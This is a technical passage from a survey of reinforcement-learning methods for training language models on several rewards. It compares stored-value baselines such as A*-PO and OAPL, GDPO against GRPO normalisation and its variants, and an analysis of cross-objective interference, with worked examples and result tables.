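Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32 on the 3-billion-parameter model. As N increased, the regression error fell steadily and the training reward rose almost as steadily, but MATH500 accuracy levelled off at about eight samples. They suggest this is because the trained model ends up about as accurate as the base model given four to eight attempts per problem, so eight samples are enough to estimate what training can achieve. For quantile rewards, Matrenok and colleagues likewise describe extra stored samples as worth the extra computation at a beta of 0.1, provided the training responses resemble the base model's.

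Eight samples are enough here partly because the values use a large beta. The estimate of V is too low on average, because the logarithm of the average of a few samples tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. This error grows as beta shrinks, since a few successes then account for nearly the whole value.

| beta | True value | Average estimate, 8 samples | Average estimate, 32 samples |
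|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

With a beta of 0.1, an estimate from eight samples is rarely close to the average in the table. It is 0 when no sample succeeds, which happens 43% of the time, and at least 0.79 otherwise. Brantley and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the base model's success rate on every prompt is above some positive minimum.

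A large beta for the values makes them easy to estimate, but they soon become too low for an improving policy. A small beta can set them higher than the policy will ever reach on average. In the experiments, results improved as beta fell, until it reached 1/8.

### Responses that the base model almost never writes

If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is an 8% chance that all of 50 samples fail, and a 66% chance that all of eight fail. When every sample fails, the problem's estimated value is 0. The policy can still learn from the problem, because the stored samples do not restrict what it writes online. A correct rollout has an advantage of 1, and an incorrect one has an advantage of 0. The policy loses this chance to learn only if the trainer uses the stored samples to filter out unsolved prompts, which A*-PO allows.

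Brantley and colleagues accept this limit because they think reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to solve problems it could not already solve in many attempts. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) found some evidence against that view in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their trained models solved more competition problems than the base model even when every model had 256 attempts per problem.

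Graded scores make poor coverage harder to notice. If one response in a thousand is far better than the rest, it can dominate the true value when beta is small, but eight samples will almost always miss it. The stored scores then look ordinary, whereas with pass/fail scoring the trainer would see eight failures and know that something may be missing.

### When the policy leaves the base model behind

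Stored values become less useful as baselines as the policy improves. For example, the prompt with two correct answers among eight has a stored value of 0.48. Once the policy solves it 95% of the time, nearly every rollout gets an advantage of 0.52, although there is little left to learn. The average squared advantage is 0.27, compared with 0.05 if the baseline had risen to 0.95, so the updates are much noisier than necessary.

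BASIS reduces this problem without sampling from the base model again. It calculates the average reward that the optimal policy would get on each prompt,

E_base[r · exp(r/beta)] / E_base[exp(r/beta)],

and lowers beta as the policy improves. With two successes in eight, this baseline is 0.29 at a beta of 5 and almost 1 at 0.01. At each step, BASIS picks the beta whose baselines best fit the rewards of the current batch, after refining each prompt's baseline with the rewards of other prompts. In a test on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, these baselines were closer to the policy's true success rates than the averages of eight fresh rollouts. The method cannot adjust a prompt with no stored successes, though, since the formula gives 0 at every beta.

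Training on stored rollouts creates a different problem. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, observe that a language model's policy changes quickly with each update, so old rollouts can destabilise training. They reuse rollouts with large advantages but delete any older than a maximum age. GRPO usually makes only about four updates per batch of rollouts, according to *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026).

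Errors in the stored value also matter more with old rollouts, because they average out only when the rollouts come from the current policy. Otherwise, a value that is too high lowers the probability of the stored responses as a group, and one that is too low raises it.

### OAPL re-estimates the values as it goes

Ritter and colleagues' method, OAPL, adapts A*-PO for old rollouts. It replaces the fixed base model with a recent copy of the policy. The copy generates eight responses per prompt, and the trainer estimates V from their scores and fits the policy to the same responses. The penalty measures distance from the copy instead of from the base model. After a set number of updates, the trainer replaces the copy with the current policy and discards the stored responses.

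It discards them because each value belongs to one version of the model. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows this by rewriting the value as

V(x) = E_q[r] + beta · KL(q ‖ p_opt),

where q is the model that wrote the responses and p_opt is the best policy when the penalty measures distance from q. Both terms change when q does. Neither can be worked out from a single response, so a method of this kind needs either a group of responses or values computed in advance. Zhang proposes a way round this that treats each token as a separate choice. The unknown value then becomes beta times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which the trainer can calculate directly. If that works well in practice, trainers could use one rollout per prompt with no preparation at all.

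In mathematics, OAPL replaced the copy of the model that generates responses every 50 updates and beat a version of GRPO that corrected for responses from a slightly outdated model. It also trained stably with 100 updates between replacements. For programming, Ritter and colleagues generated responses only twice. They first drew eight per prompt from a 14-billion-parameter base model, dropped prompts with no correct response and trained for one pass of about 400 updates. They then drew eight new responses for each of 4,000 prompts and trained on those for four passes.

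The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same base with a variant of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early responses count as half. OAPL saves samples by training on the same responses repeatedly, whereas A*-PO draws fewer responses per prompt. The comparison somewhat favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%.

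### Advantage Matching returns to fresh groups

*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) keeps the squared error but drops the stored values and uses the current policy's own advantage as the target. For each prompt, the method samples 16 responses, subtracts the KL penalty from each reward, and compares each result with the average of the other 15. The paper proves that beta · ln(p/p_base) equals this advantage on every response only if the policy is optimal. Because the baseline comes from the current policy, it changes as the policy trains and does not depend on which responses the base model generated.

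Advantage Matching requires a full group of rollouts per prompt, so it uses the samples better but doesn't reduce their number. In practice, a slightly outdated copy of the policy generates the responses. Do and colleagues correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy. They also leave the KL penalty out of the baseline, which raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 43.2% on one model.

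A hybrid version adds written solutions from an existing dataset, which could supply good answers that the base model almost never produces. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | Advantage Matching | With written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.8 | 40.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.3 |

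The solutions clearly helped only the model that already specialised in mathematics. Do and colleagues suspect that its own reasoning was closest to the written solutions. Their loss would favour such a model, because it weights each solution by its probability under the current policy. Solutions the policy would almost never write therefore count for very little, even though those are the ones its own samples lack. The paper doesn't compare its method with A*-PO or OAPL, so it doesn't show whether fresh groups are worth the extra computation.

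### Several dimensions: store the vectors

With a reward vector, the value depends on the weights w:

V(x, w) = beta · ln E_base[exp(w · r / beta)],

where w · r is the weighted sum of a response's scores. This is not linear in the weights, so a trainer who stores one optimal value per dimension cannot combine them into the value for the weighted sum. The locked-door example, with its original scores and beta at 1, shows the size of the error.

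| Weight on helpfulness / harmlessness | True value | Weighted average of the two separate values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0 / 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The averaged figure is too high because it assumes that one policy can be as helpful as the most helpful policy and as harmless as the most harmless one. With equal weights, all three responses score 0.5 and each should have an advantage of 0, but the averaged figure gives each −0.31.

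A developer who stores the reward vectors can recompute the value exactly as the formula requires, for any weights, without generating new responses. The same scores also work with a product, a gate or any other rule that combines them. Five scores for each of 60,000 responses come to 300,000 numbers, which take up only about a megabyte. If the developer also keeps the text of the responses, they can add a sixth dimension later with 60,000 scoring passes.

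Recomputing the values also makes it practical to change weights during a run. In their hybrid training, Do and colleagues raised the weight on accuracy from 0 to 2/3 over the first 1,000 steps while also rewarding correct formatting. A method that stores values would have to recompute them whenever the weight changed, which takes almost no time if the vectors are available.

The same vectors could also be used to compute the weights, because the dual function for a safety constraint is the average of V over the prompts. That calculation needed about 100 responses per prompt, whereas A*-PO, which used a larger beta and a simpler reward, levelled off in accuracy at eight.

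Coverage also gets worse as criteria are added. Suppose that 30% of the base model's responses are correct, 30% are concise, and the two are independent. Eight samples have a 6% chance of including no correct response, and the same chance of including no concise one. But only 9% of responses are both, so the chance that the eight samples include no such response is 47%. If correct answers tend to be long, that chance is higher. New weights can also favor responses that counted for little under the old ones, so a sample that was large enough for one weighting may be too small for another.

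No study appears to have directly tested precomputed optimal values with several rewards. Brantley and colleagues tested A*-PO on one right-or-wrong score, and OAPL's experiments also rewarded only correct solutions. Gong and colleagues tested BASIS on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where it earned more reward late in training than other single-rollout methods, but it takes a single reward per response. The closest experiment is in *ORPG* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model on separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Before training, it computes statistics on held-out prompts to calibrate the scores, but it still samples a group of responses per prompt to get a baseline for each score.

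## How should several rewards be normalised during online training?

Even with several rewards, trainers usually get their baselines from fresh groups of rollouts. GRPO can normalise the total reward, or normalise each reward separately and then add the results. *GDPO*, an NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), argues that most projects add the rewards first without checking whether GRPO suits the sum.

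### What adding first loses

Suppose GRPO draws two rollouts and gives each a 0 or 1 for correctness and a 0 or 1 for format. If the first fails both tests and the second passes one, the total rewards are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout instead passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, and the second rollout gets no more credit for passing two tests than for passing one.

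With only two rollouts, the same thing happens to any single reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A larger group shows a loss that is specific to adding rewards:

| Rollout | Correct | Short enough | Total | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
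| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Only one rollout reached the right answer, but summing the rewards before normalising gives it the same advantage as the two short wrong answers. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that GRPO cannot distinguish reward vectors with the same weighted sum.

### How GDPO works

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled normalization Policy Optimization, changes only the calculation of the advantage:

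1. For each reward k, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation σ_k. A reward that is the same for every rollout contributes zero.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight w_k and add them up.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divide by their standard deviation.

When the second of two rollouts passes both tests, each reward contributes −0.71 to the first rollout and 0.71 to the second, so the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. When it passes only one test, the sums are −0.71 and 0.71. Step 3 divides every sum in the batch by the same number, so the first case still produces an update twice as strong as the second. This step also stops advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some of NVIDIA's runs failed to converge without it, and *C-MORAL* (2026), which uses GDPO to design molecules, also found it important for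 stable training.

GDPO still loses some distinctions between rollouts. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and state that GDPO produces non-zero advantages. Under their formulas, however, the first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, and the sums are zero. Two equally weighted rewards that rank the rollouts in exactly opposite ways, like those in the locked-door example, can cancel under either method.

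The sum in step 2 can also be written as

Σ (w_k / σ_k) · (r_k − mean_k).

GDPO therefore trains on a weighted sum of rewards whose weights change from prompt to prompt, with extra weight on whichever reward varied least. GRPO keeps the chosen weights and divides the total by its standard deviation. Switching between them changes the trade-off between rewards, so a better result may not come from preserving more information.

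The two methods also differ in how large an update each prompt produces. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. GRPO's divisor is therefore larger when rewards rise together and smaller when they move in opposite directions. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer GDPO, because a divisor close to zero turns noise into large advantages. If the helpfulness and harmlessness scores of four rollouts nearly cancel, leaving totals between 0.500 and 0.501, GRPO still scales those totals to a standard deviation of one.

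### NVIDIA's experiments

The first experiment trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 scored the structure of the response, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 scored how well the tool names and parameters matched the right ones. Each run lasted 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt, and the results are average scores on a public tool-calling test over five runs.

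| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The correctness scale is six times as wide as the format scale, so a plain sum gives correctness more weight. GDPO removes that extra weight, so part of the gain may come from a better balance between the two rewards. A developer could also get that balance by putting both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and running ordinary GRPO. The 0% in the third row fits this explanation, because without the division, a group in which only the format varies produces a much weaker update than one in which correctness varies.

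The mathematics experiment used two rewards, each either 0 or 1, for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training ran for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives mean accuracy over five sets of problems, followed by the share of responses over the token limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% / 63.1% | 51.8% / 4.0% | 55.0% / 2.4% |
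| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% / 33.4% | 70.6% / 1.2% | 70.9% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% / 54.2% | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.8% / 0.2% |

GDPO's accuracy gain over GRPO is large only for the smallest model. On that model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, so some of the 3.2-point gap reflects a GRPO run that was already getting worse. An earlier GRPO checkpoint might have scored higher. On the other two models, GDPO mainly reduced the number of overlong responses, which GRPO had already made rare.

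In the coding experiment, DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained for 400 steps on three rewards: the share of test cases passed, a length reward available only to fully correct programs, and a reward for running without errors. GDPO and GRPO both passed 62% of test cases on average across four test sets. With only the first two rewards, GDPO had passed 63.4% and GRPO 60.9%. Adding the third reward therefore removed GDPO's lead on the main objective, but GDPO kept its lead on the secondary ones, with fewer overlong responses (12.1%, compared with 15.5%) and fewer programs with errors (12.8%, compared with 14.2%).

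### Changing the weight or changing the condition

A natural way to prioritise correct answers over short ones is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-7B by keeping the correctness weight at 1 and training with four length weights. They then repeated the runs with a gated reward, which gave credit for length only when the answer was correct. Each cell again shows mean accuracy and the share of overlong responses.

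| Length weight | GRPO, any answer | GDPO, any answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.8% / 0.2% | 68.3% / 10.7% | 70.4% / 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% / 1.0% | 68.7% / 0.5% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 70.4% / 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% / 0.9% | 68.6% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 17.1% | 70.8% / 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% / 2.1% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 70.6% / 20.2% | 71.2% / 13.8% |

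Without the gate, halving the length weight hardly changed either measure. With the gate, GDPO's accuracy rose by 1.6 points at full weight, and long responses became steadily more common as the weight was lowered. The gate helped GRPO nearly as much as it helped GDPO at the lower weights, but not at full weight.

GRPO's normalisation partly explains this. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the total reward is the length reward times its weight. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the policy towards brevity as strongly as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a severe case in agents trained with GRPO, where an added reward depended on how well the agent predicted its next observation. Changing that reward's coefficient tenfold had no consistent effect on the normalised signal, and training collapsed at every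 setting.

GDPO does not cancel the weight in this way, but its results barely changed either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being a much easier objective than correctness. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods reached a nearly full length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. The gate, by contrast, gives a wrong answer no reward for being short, so the length reward no longer discourages long attempts on problems the policy cannot yet solve. The rise in overlong responses was largest on AIME, the hardest of the five problem sets.

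The experiment compares a gated length reward with an ungated one but does not include training on correctness alone, so it does not contradict Leng and colleagues' finding that a gated length reward can harm performance on mathematics.

### How separate normalisation treats rare events

Suppose fifteen of sixteen rollouts have the right format and one does not. The failure gets a format advantage of −3.75, and the other fifteen get 0.25 each. Dividing by sixteen instead of fifteen when computing the standard deviation changes the failure's advantage to −3.87.

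Suppose half of the sixteen answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one with a broken format. GDPO gives that answer 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for format, which sum to −2.78. Wrong answers in the right format get −0.72, so the update pushes the correct answer with a formatting mistake down almost four times as hard as a wrong answer. GRPO would give both kinds of answer −0.85.

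A developer may want rare events to produce large advantages when those events are serious. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on agents that assist caregivers, presents this as a benefit because it lets infrequent safety violations influence training. If the rare event is a judge's mistake, GDPO magnifies the mistake just as much. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, for a single reward, that dividing by the standard deviation puts a lower limit on the noise in the update, and that this limit rises as the reward's variance falls. The same reasoning should apply to each reward that GDPO normalises. Adding the rewards before normalising offers some protection, because trivial differences in harmlessness stay small next to real differences in helpfulness. This protection disappears when every rollout has the same helpfulness reward.

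Over a whole batch, however, GDPO gives less total influence to rewards that rarely vary, as Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, show. In a group of G rollouts, the squared advantages of one reward add up to G − 1 if the reward varies and to zero if it does not. A reward's total over the batch is therefore proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. For a yes-or-no reward with success rate p, that share is on average

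1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If 99% of responses have the right format, only 4% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure, compared with 15% of groups of sixteen. In the few groups that contain a failure, it is penalised heavily, and the other groups provide no training signal for format. At step 40 of a mathematics run, the squared advantages for length totalled only 31% to 46% of those for correctness. Larger groups help. In the same study, GDPO learned the tool-calling format slowly and inconsistently with four rollouts per prompt but reliably with sixteen.

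### Four unsuccessful runs with a search agent

Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026), which proposed the gradual correctness gate, also reports four failed attempts at separate normalisation. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent on five scores: answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma calls the method GDPO, which here stands for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and distinguishes it from NVIDIA's GDPO, though both normalise each score within the group.

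The first run used the five scores directly and failed. The second used scores for search strategy and crashed or became unstable. The third gated those scores and ran out of memory around step 213 without learning anything. The fourth rewarded the marginal usefulness of actions within a budget and had learned nothing by about step 250. None of the four beat an earlier agent trained on a single gated reward.

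The evidence for what Verma calls a clean negative result is weak. The book gives no test scores for the four runs, which all used the same task. The last three also changed what the reward measured, so they do not isolate the effect of normalisation. Running out of memory is an engineering failure that could happen with any method of computing advantages.

Dilution, which the book mentions, is a more plausible explanation than its main one, which is that separately normalised signals for accuracy, grounding and cost contradict one another because they are correlated. Signals that rise together reinforce each other when added, and only the cost score would clearly oppose the others, since a thorough search costs more. Dilution occurs because a small penalty on cost or redundancy has little effect on a raw sum, but after separate normalisation it has as much influence as answer accuracy unless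 the weights compensate. NVIDIA's method faces the same risk, but it can still be used for search tasks, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trained a search model with it.

Verma's practical advice is to keep correctness dominant and make secondary rewards depend on it, which agrees with NVIDIA's gated length experiment.

### Independent comparisons

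Two later studies provide better evidence because they ran both GRPO and NVIDIA's GDPO as baselines for their own methods. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tool-calling and mathematics experiments on the same families of models. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on seven rewards, covering format, four successive checks from valid syntax to passing every test, similarity to a reference solution, and speed.

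| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | Accuracy / correct format | 48.5% / 81.0% | 50.4% / 97.1% |
| Tool calling, 3B | Accuracy / correct format | 52.6% / 88.8% | 53.7% / 96.6% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy / overlong | 45.5% / 11.0% | 44.1% / 8.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy / overlong | 62.1% / 8.1% | 60.8% / 7.6% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy / overlong | 58.3% / 9.7% | 57.5% / 6.8% |
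| Coding, 0.5B | Problems solved | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| Coding, 1.5B | Problems solved | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Coding, 3B | Problems solved | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Coding, 7B | Problems solved | 47.3% | 48.9% |

The tool-calling result holds up, and the improvement in correct formatting is much larger than in NVIDIA's own tests. Most of the improvement comes from multi-turn conversations, where the share of correctly formatted outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 43% to 91%. On single requests, both methods were already close to 100%.

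In mathematics, GDPO was less accurate than GRPO on all three models. It also produced slightly fewer answers that were both correct and within the length limit. These figures come from step 50. NVIDIA trained for 500 steps and saw GRPO deteriorate after about 400, so GDPO's advantage may appear only in long runs. At step 100, GRPO was still about a point more accurate on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and had fewer overlong responses (0.7% versus 1.5%).

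In coding, the two methods performed equally well except on the largest model. Across these studies, GDPO helps most consistently in tool calling, where the raw rewards have very different scales. In mathematics, where both rewards are 0 or 1, the evidence is mixed.

### Variants that adjust the signals further

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DARA, gives more weight to rewards that vary in fewer groups. It multiplies each reward's advantages by a factor of at most 5. To get the factor, it divides the largest share of groups in which any reward varies by the share in which this reward varies, then takes the square root. This makes the total of squared advantages equal across rewards unless the cap applies. On the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, DARA brought 99% of responses within the length limit by step 50, compared with step 142 for GDPO, but its accuracy at step 50 was 1.5 points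 lower. A second version, which strengthens only the positive advantages, reached 99% at step 56 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GDPO.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (Alibaba, 2026) argue in *GD²PO* that positive and negative advantages still cancel when GDPO adds them. The stricter version of their method discards any rollout that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another, then scales the prompt's update by the share of rollouts kept. In the earlier four-rollout example, this would discard the first three rollouts, including the only correct answer, and the update would only make the fourth less likely, at a quarter of the strength.

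*GPDPO* (2026) measured how often such a filter discards useful responses. Over 200 steps of tool-calling training with two rewards, 23% of the 35,937 discarded responses matched the correct tool calls exactly. With three rewards, 27% did. The Alibaba paper reports that its method significantly outperforms GDPO, but Zheng and colleagues' own implementation of the stricter version finished within 0.4 points of GDPO's accuracy on every model in both tasks.

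*SAW* (2026) changes the weights as training progresses. In tool calling, the model learned the format sooner than with plain GDPO but ended at about the same level, because both rewards had nearly reached their maximum. The gains were larger on summarising Reddit posts, where the rewards could keep rising.

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total and changes only the divisor, replacing its covariances with correlations. Each reward that varies then affects the divisor equally, whatever its scale. The developer's weights stay intact, and a group in which only a minor reward varies produces a small update instead of a full-sized one. Models trained with CorrGRPO solved more coding problems on average than those trained with GRPO or GDPO at all four sizes, with 51.5% on the largest. Much of that lead comes from a test of 228 problems, on which CorrGRPO models solved 55 and GRPO models 36.

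### Adoption in 2026

Developers can easily try GDPO. In TRL, a widely used training library, a single setting makes the GRPO trainer normalise each reward separately before adding them together, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. The GDPO paper also links to versions for two other libraries, verl and NVIDIA's NeMo RL.

Several specialised projects have used GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generators, and *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to turn symbolic music into programs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) trains a model to label unsafe behaviour by AI agents on three criteria. It uses GDPO because many labels are only partly right, and summing the rewards would hide which part. These projects show that GDPO is practical for varied tasks, but choosing it for its stated advantages does not test whether it outperforms GRPO.

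Public documents suggest that at least two large open models use other methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* guide names GRPO for the stage that trains the model on verifiable rewards. That stage could still combine several rewards as GDPO does, because libraries can offer GDPO's order of operations inside a GRPO trainer. According to Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3.2 combines outcome rewards, length penalties and a reward for consistent language, and omits the division by the standard deviation. In NVIDIA's tool-calling experiment, the model trained without that division never learned the format, which suggests that the right normalisation depends heavily on the rewards and the rest of the training setup.

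## Why does one dimension improve while another gets worse?

Normalising rewards differently changes the balance between them, but the combined score can still rise while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang (2026) call this failure cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They derive a rule for predicting it from the policy's own responses and test for it under nine ways of combining rewards. Tanwar and Atanasova found that interference can also begin earlier, inside a reward model trained on mixed preferences.

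### The covariance law

Consider one small training step on a combined score s. The ideal step maximises the average of s minus a KL penalty that measures distance from the current policy p instead of the base model. Writing η for 1/beta, the closed-form optimum gives the new policy:

p_new(y) = p(y) · exp(η · s(y)) / Z.

When η is small, exp(η · s) is close to 1 + η · s, and Z is close to 1 + η · E_p[s]. Dividing one by the other gives

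p_new(y) ≈ p(y) · (1 + η · (s(y) − E_p[s])).

Responses with above-average combined scores become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by r_m, the score on dimension m, and adding up over all responses gives the change in that dimension's average:

change in E[r_m] ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s).

The covariance is positive if responses with high combined scores also tend to score high on dimension m, and negative if they tend to score low. With many prompts, the law uses the average of the covariances within each prompt. Pooling responses across prompts could give the wrong sign. For example, if easy questions get short, correct answers and hard ones get long, wrong answers, brevity and accuracy are positively correlated across the pooled responses, even if shortening the answer to any one question makes it less accurate.

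In the locked-door example, helpfulness and harmlessness have a covariance of −2/3 under the base model. If the model is trained on helpfulness alone with beta at 10, the law predicts a fall of 0.067 in harmlessness, which matches the exact formula. With beta at 1, the law is less accurate because the step is no longer small, and it predicts a fall of 0.67 instead of the 0.58 calculated earlier.

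For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m · Var(r_m) + the sum over other dimensions j of w_j · Cov(r_m, r_j).

The variance of a dimension's own score always pushes that score up, and only negative covariances with other dimensions can pull it down. If the score varies little from one response to the next, the upward push is small and negative covariances can easily outweigh it.

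### Choosing weights that raise both dimensions

Suppose half of a policy's responses to a prompt are short and score 1 for brevity, and the other half are long and score 0. Brevity then has a variance of 0.25. Suppose also that accuracy, graded from 0 to 1, has a variance of 0.04 and averages 0.24 lower on the short responses. The covariance between the two scores is then −0.06.

| Weight on accuracy / brevity | Accuracy's covariance with the sum | Brevity's covariance with the sum |
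|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02 | 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 |
| 2 / 1 | 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 | 0.25 − 0.12 = 0.13 |
| 5 / 1 | 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 |

Accuracy falls when the weights are equal. Both dimensions rise when accuracy's weight is doubled, or set anywhere between 1.5 and about 4.2. For two dimensions, a range like this exists unless their scores move in exactly opposite directions, as in the locked-door example, where no choice of weights can raise both.

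Whether a reward rises or falls can change during training because the covariances depend on the responses the policy currently writes. If those responses become less varied and the variance of accuracy halves to 0.02, a weight of 2 on accuracy gives 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so accuracy starts to fall at a weight that used to raise it. The covariance between the rewards can change too. Early in training, long responses may run out of tokens before reaching an answer, so shorter ones are more often right. Once the policy reliably finishes its answers, it may have to skip necessary steps to shorten them further.

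A trainer who has stored reward vectors for the base model's responses can calculate these covariances before training, but they apply only to the first step. For later steps, the trainer can calculate them from the groups of rollouts that GRPO already draws. Lu and Jiang prove that the law still holds under GRPO's limit on probability changes, as long as the limit removes only a small enough part of the update.

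### How widespread is interference?

Lu and Jiang tested five methods that combine rewards and four that combine gradients. The reward methods included fixed equal weights, a Lagrangian method and a smooth form of Tchebycheff scalarization, which focuses on the largest shortfall. Most runs used REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and does not limit probability changes.

The main task was MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with three yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a boxed answer and some sign of step-by-step structure, such as two list items or two words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required fewer tokens than the average training rollout so far. As the policy's responses shorten, that average falls, so a response must be shorter to earn the reward.

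Lu and Jiang tested ten methods, including their own, on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. They counted a run as showing interference if one reward fell from its peak by more than noise and more than 15% of its range, while another improved after that peak. Nineteen runs showed interference, 18 of them on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three rewards, one did not learn the task, and only equal weighting showed interference. Repeating the runs with GRPO gave a similar pattern, with interference in 21 runs.

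Accuracy also fell in two larger models, from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

Accuracy can also drift down in ordinary reinforcement learning, so Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on each reward alone.

| Training reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Response length in tokens |
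|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Training on accuracy alone caused less than half the drop seen with all three rewards, so most of the drop comes from combining them. It also raised clarity to 0.893, so accuracy and clarity are largely compatible. The policy trained on all three rewards wrote less than a quarter as much, which suggests that the conciseness reward is the main cause of the drop.

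### Where the law does not fit the results

The best support comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. Helpfulness fell by 0.04 while instruction-following rose by 0.19, and helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of training prompts. But its average covariance was slightly positive, so the law would predict a small rise in helpfulness.

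Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 0.50 to 0.36, even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The share of programming tasks solved also fell, from 0.565 to 0.424, even though its average covariance was clearly positive. Lu and Jiang explain such mismatches by the fact that the law covers only a single step. This explanation is incomplete, because a series of small steps that each raise accuracy should raise it overall.

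The gap between the ideal step and real training may matter more. A real update changes weights the model uses for every prompt, so learning to shorten one answer can shorten others. The covariances also come from training prompts, while the accuracies come from test prompts. Only about 300 of the 500 MATH-500 problems were available for training. A policy that had partly memorised them could skip the working and still answer correctly, then fail on new problems by doing the same. Accuracy on the training problems would help test this, but the paper reports only test results.

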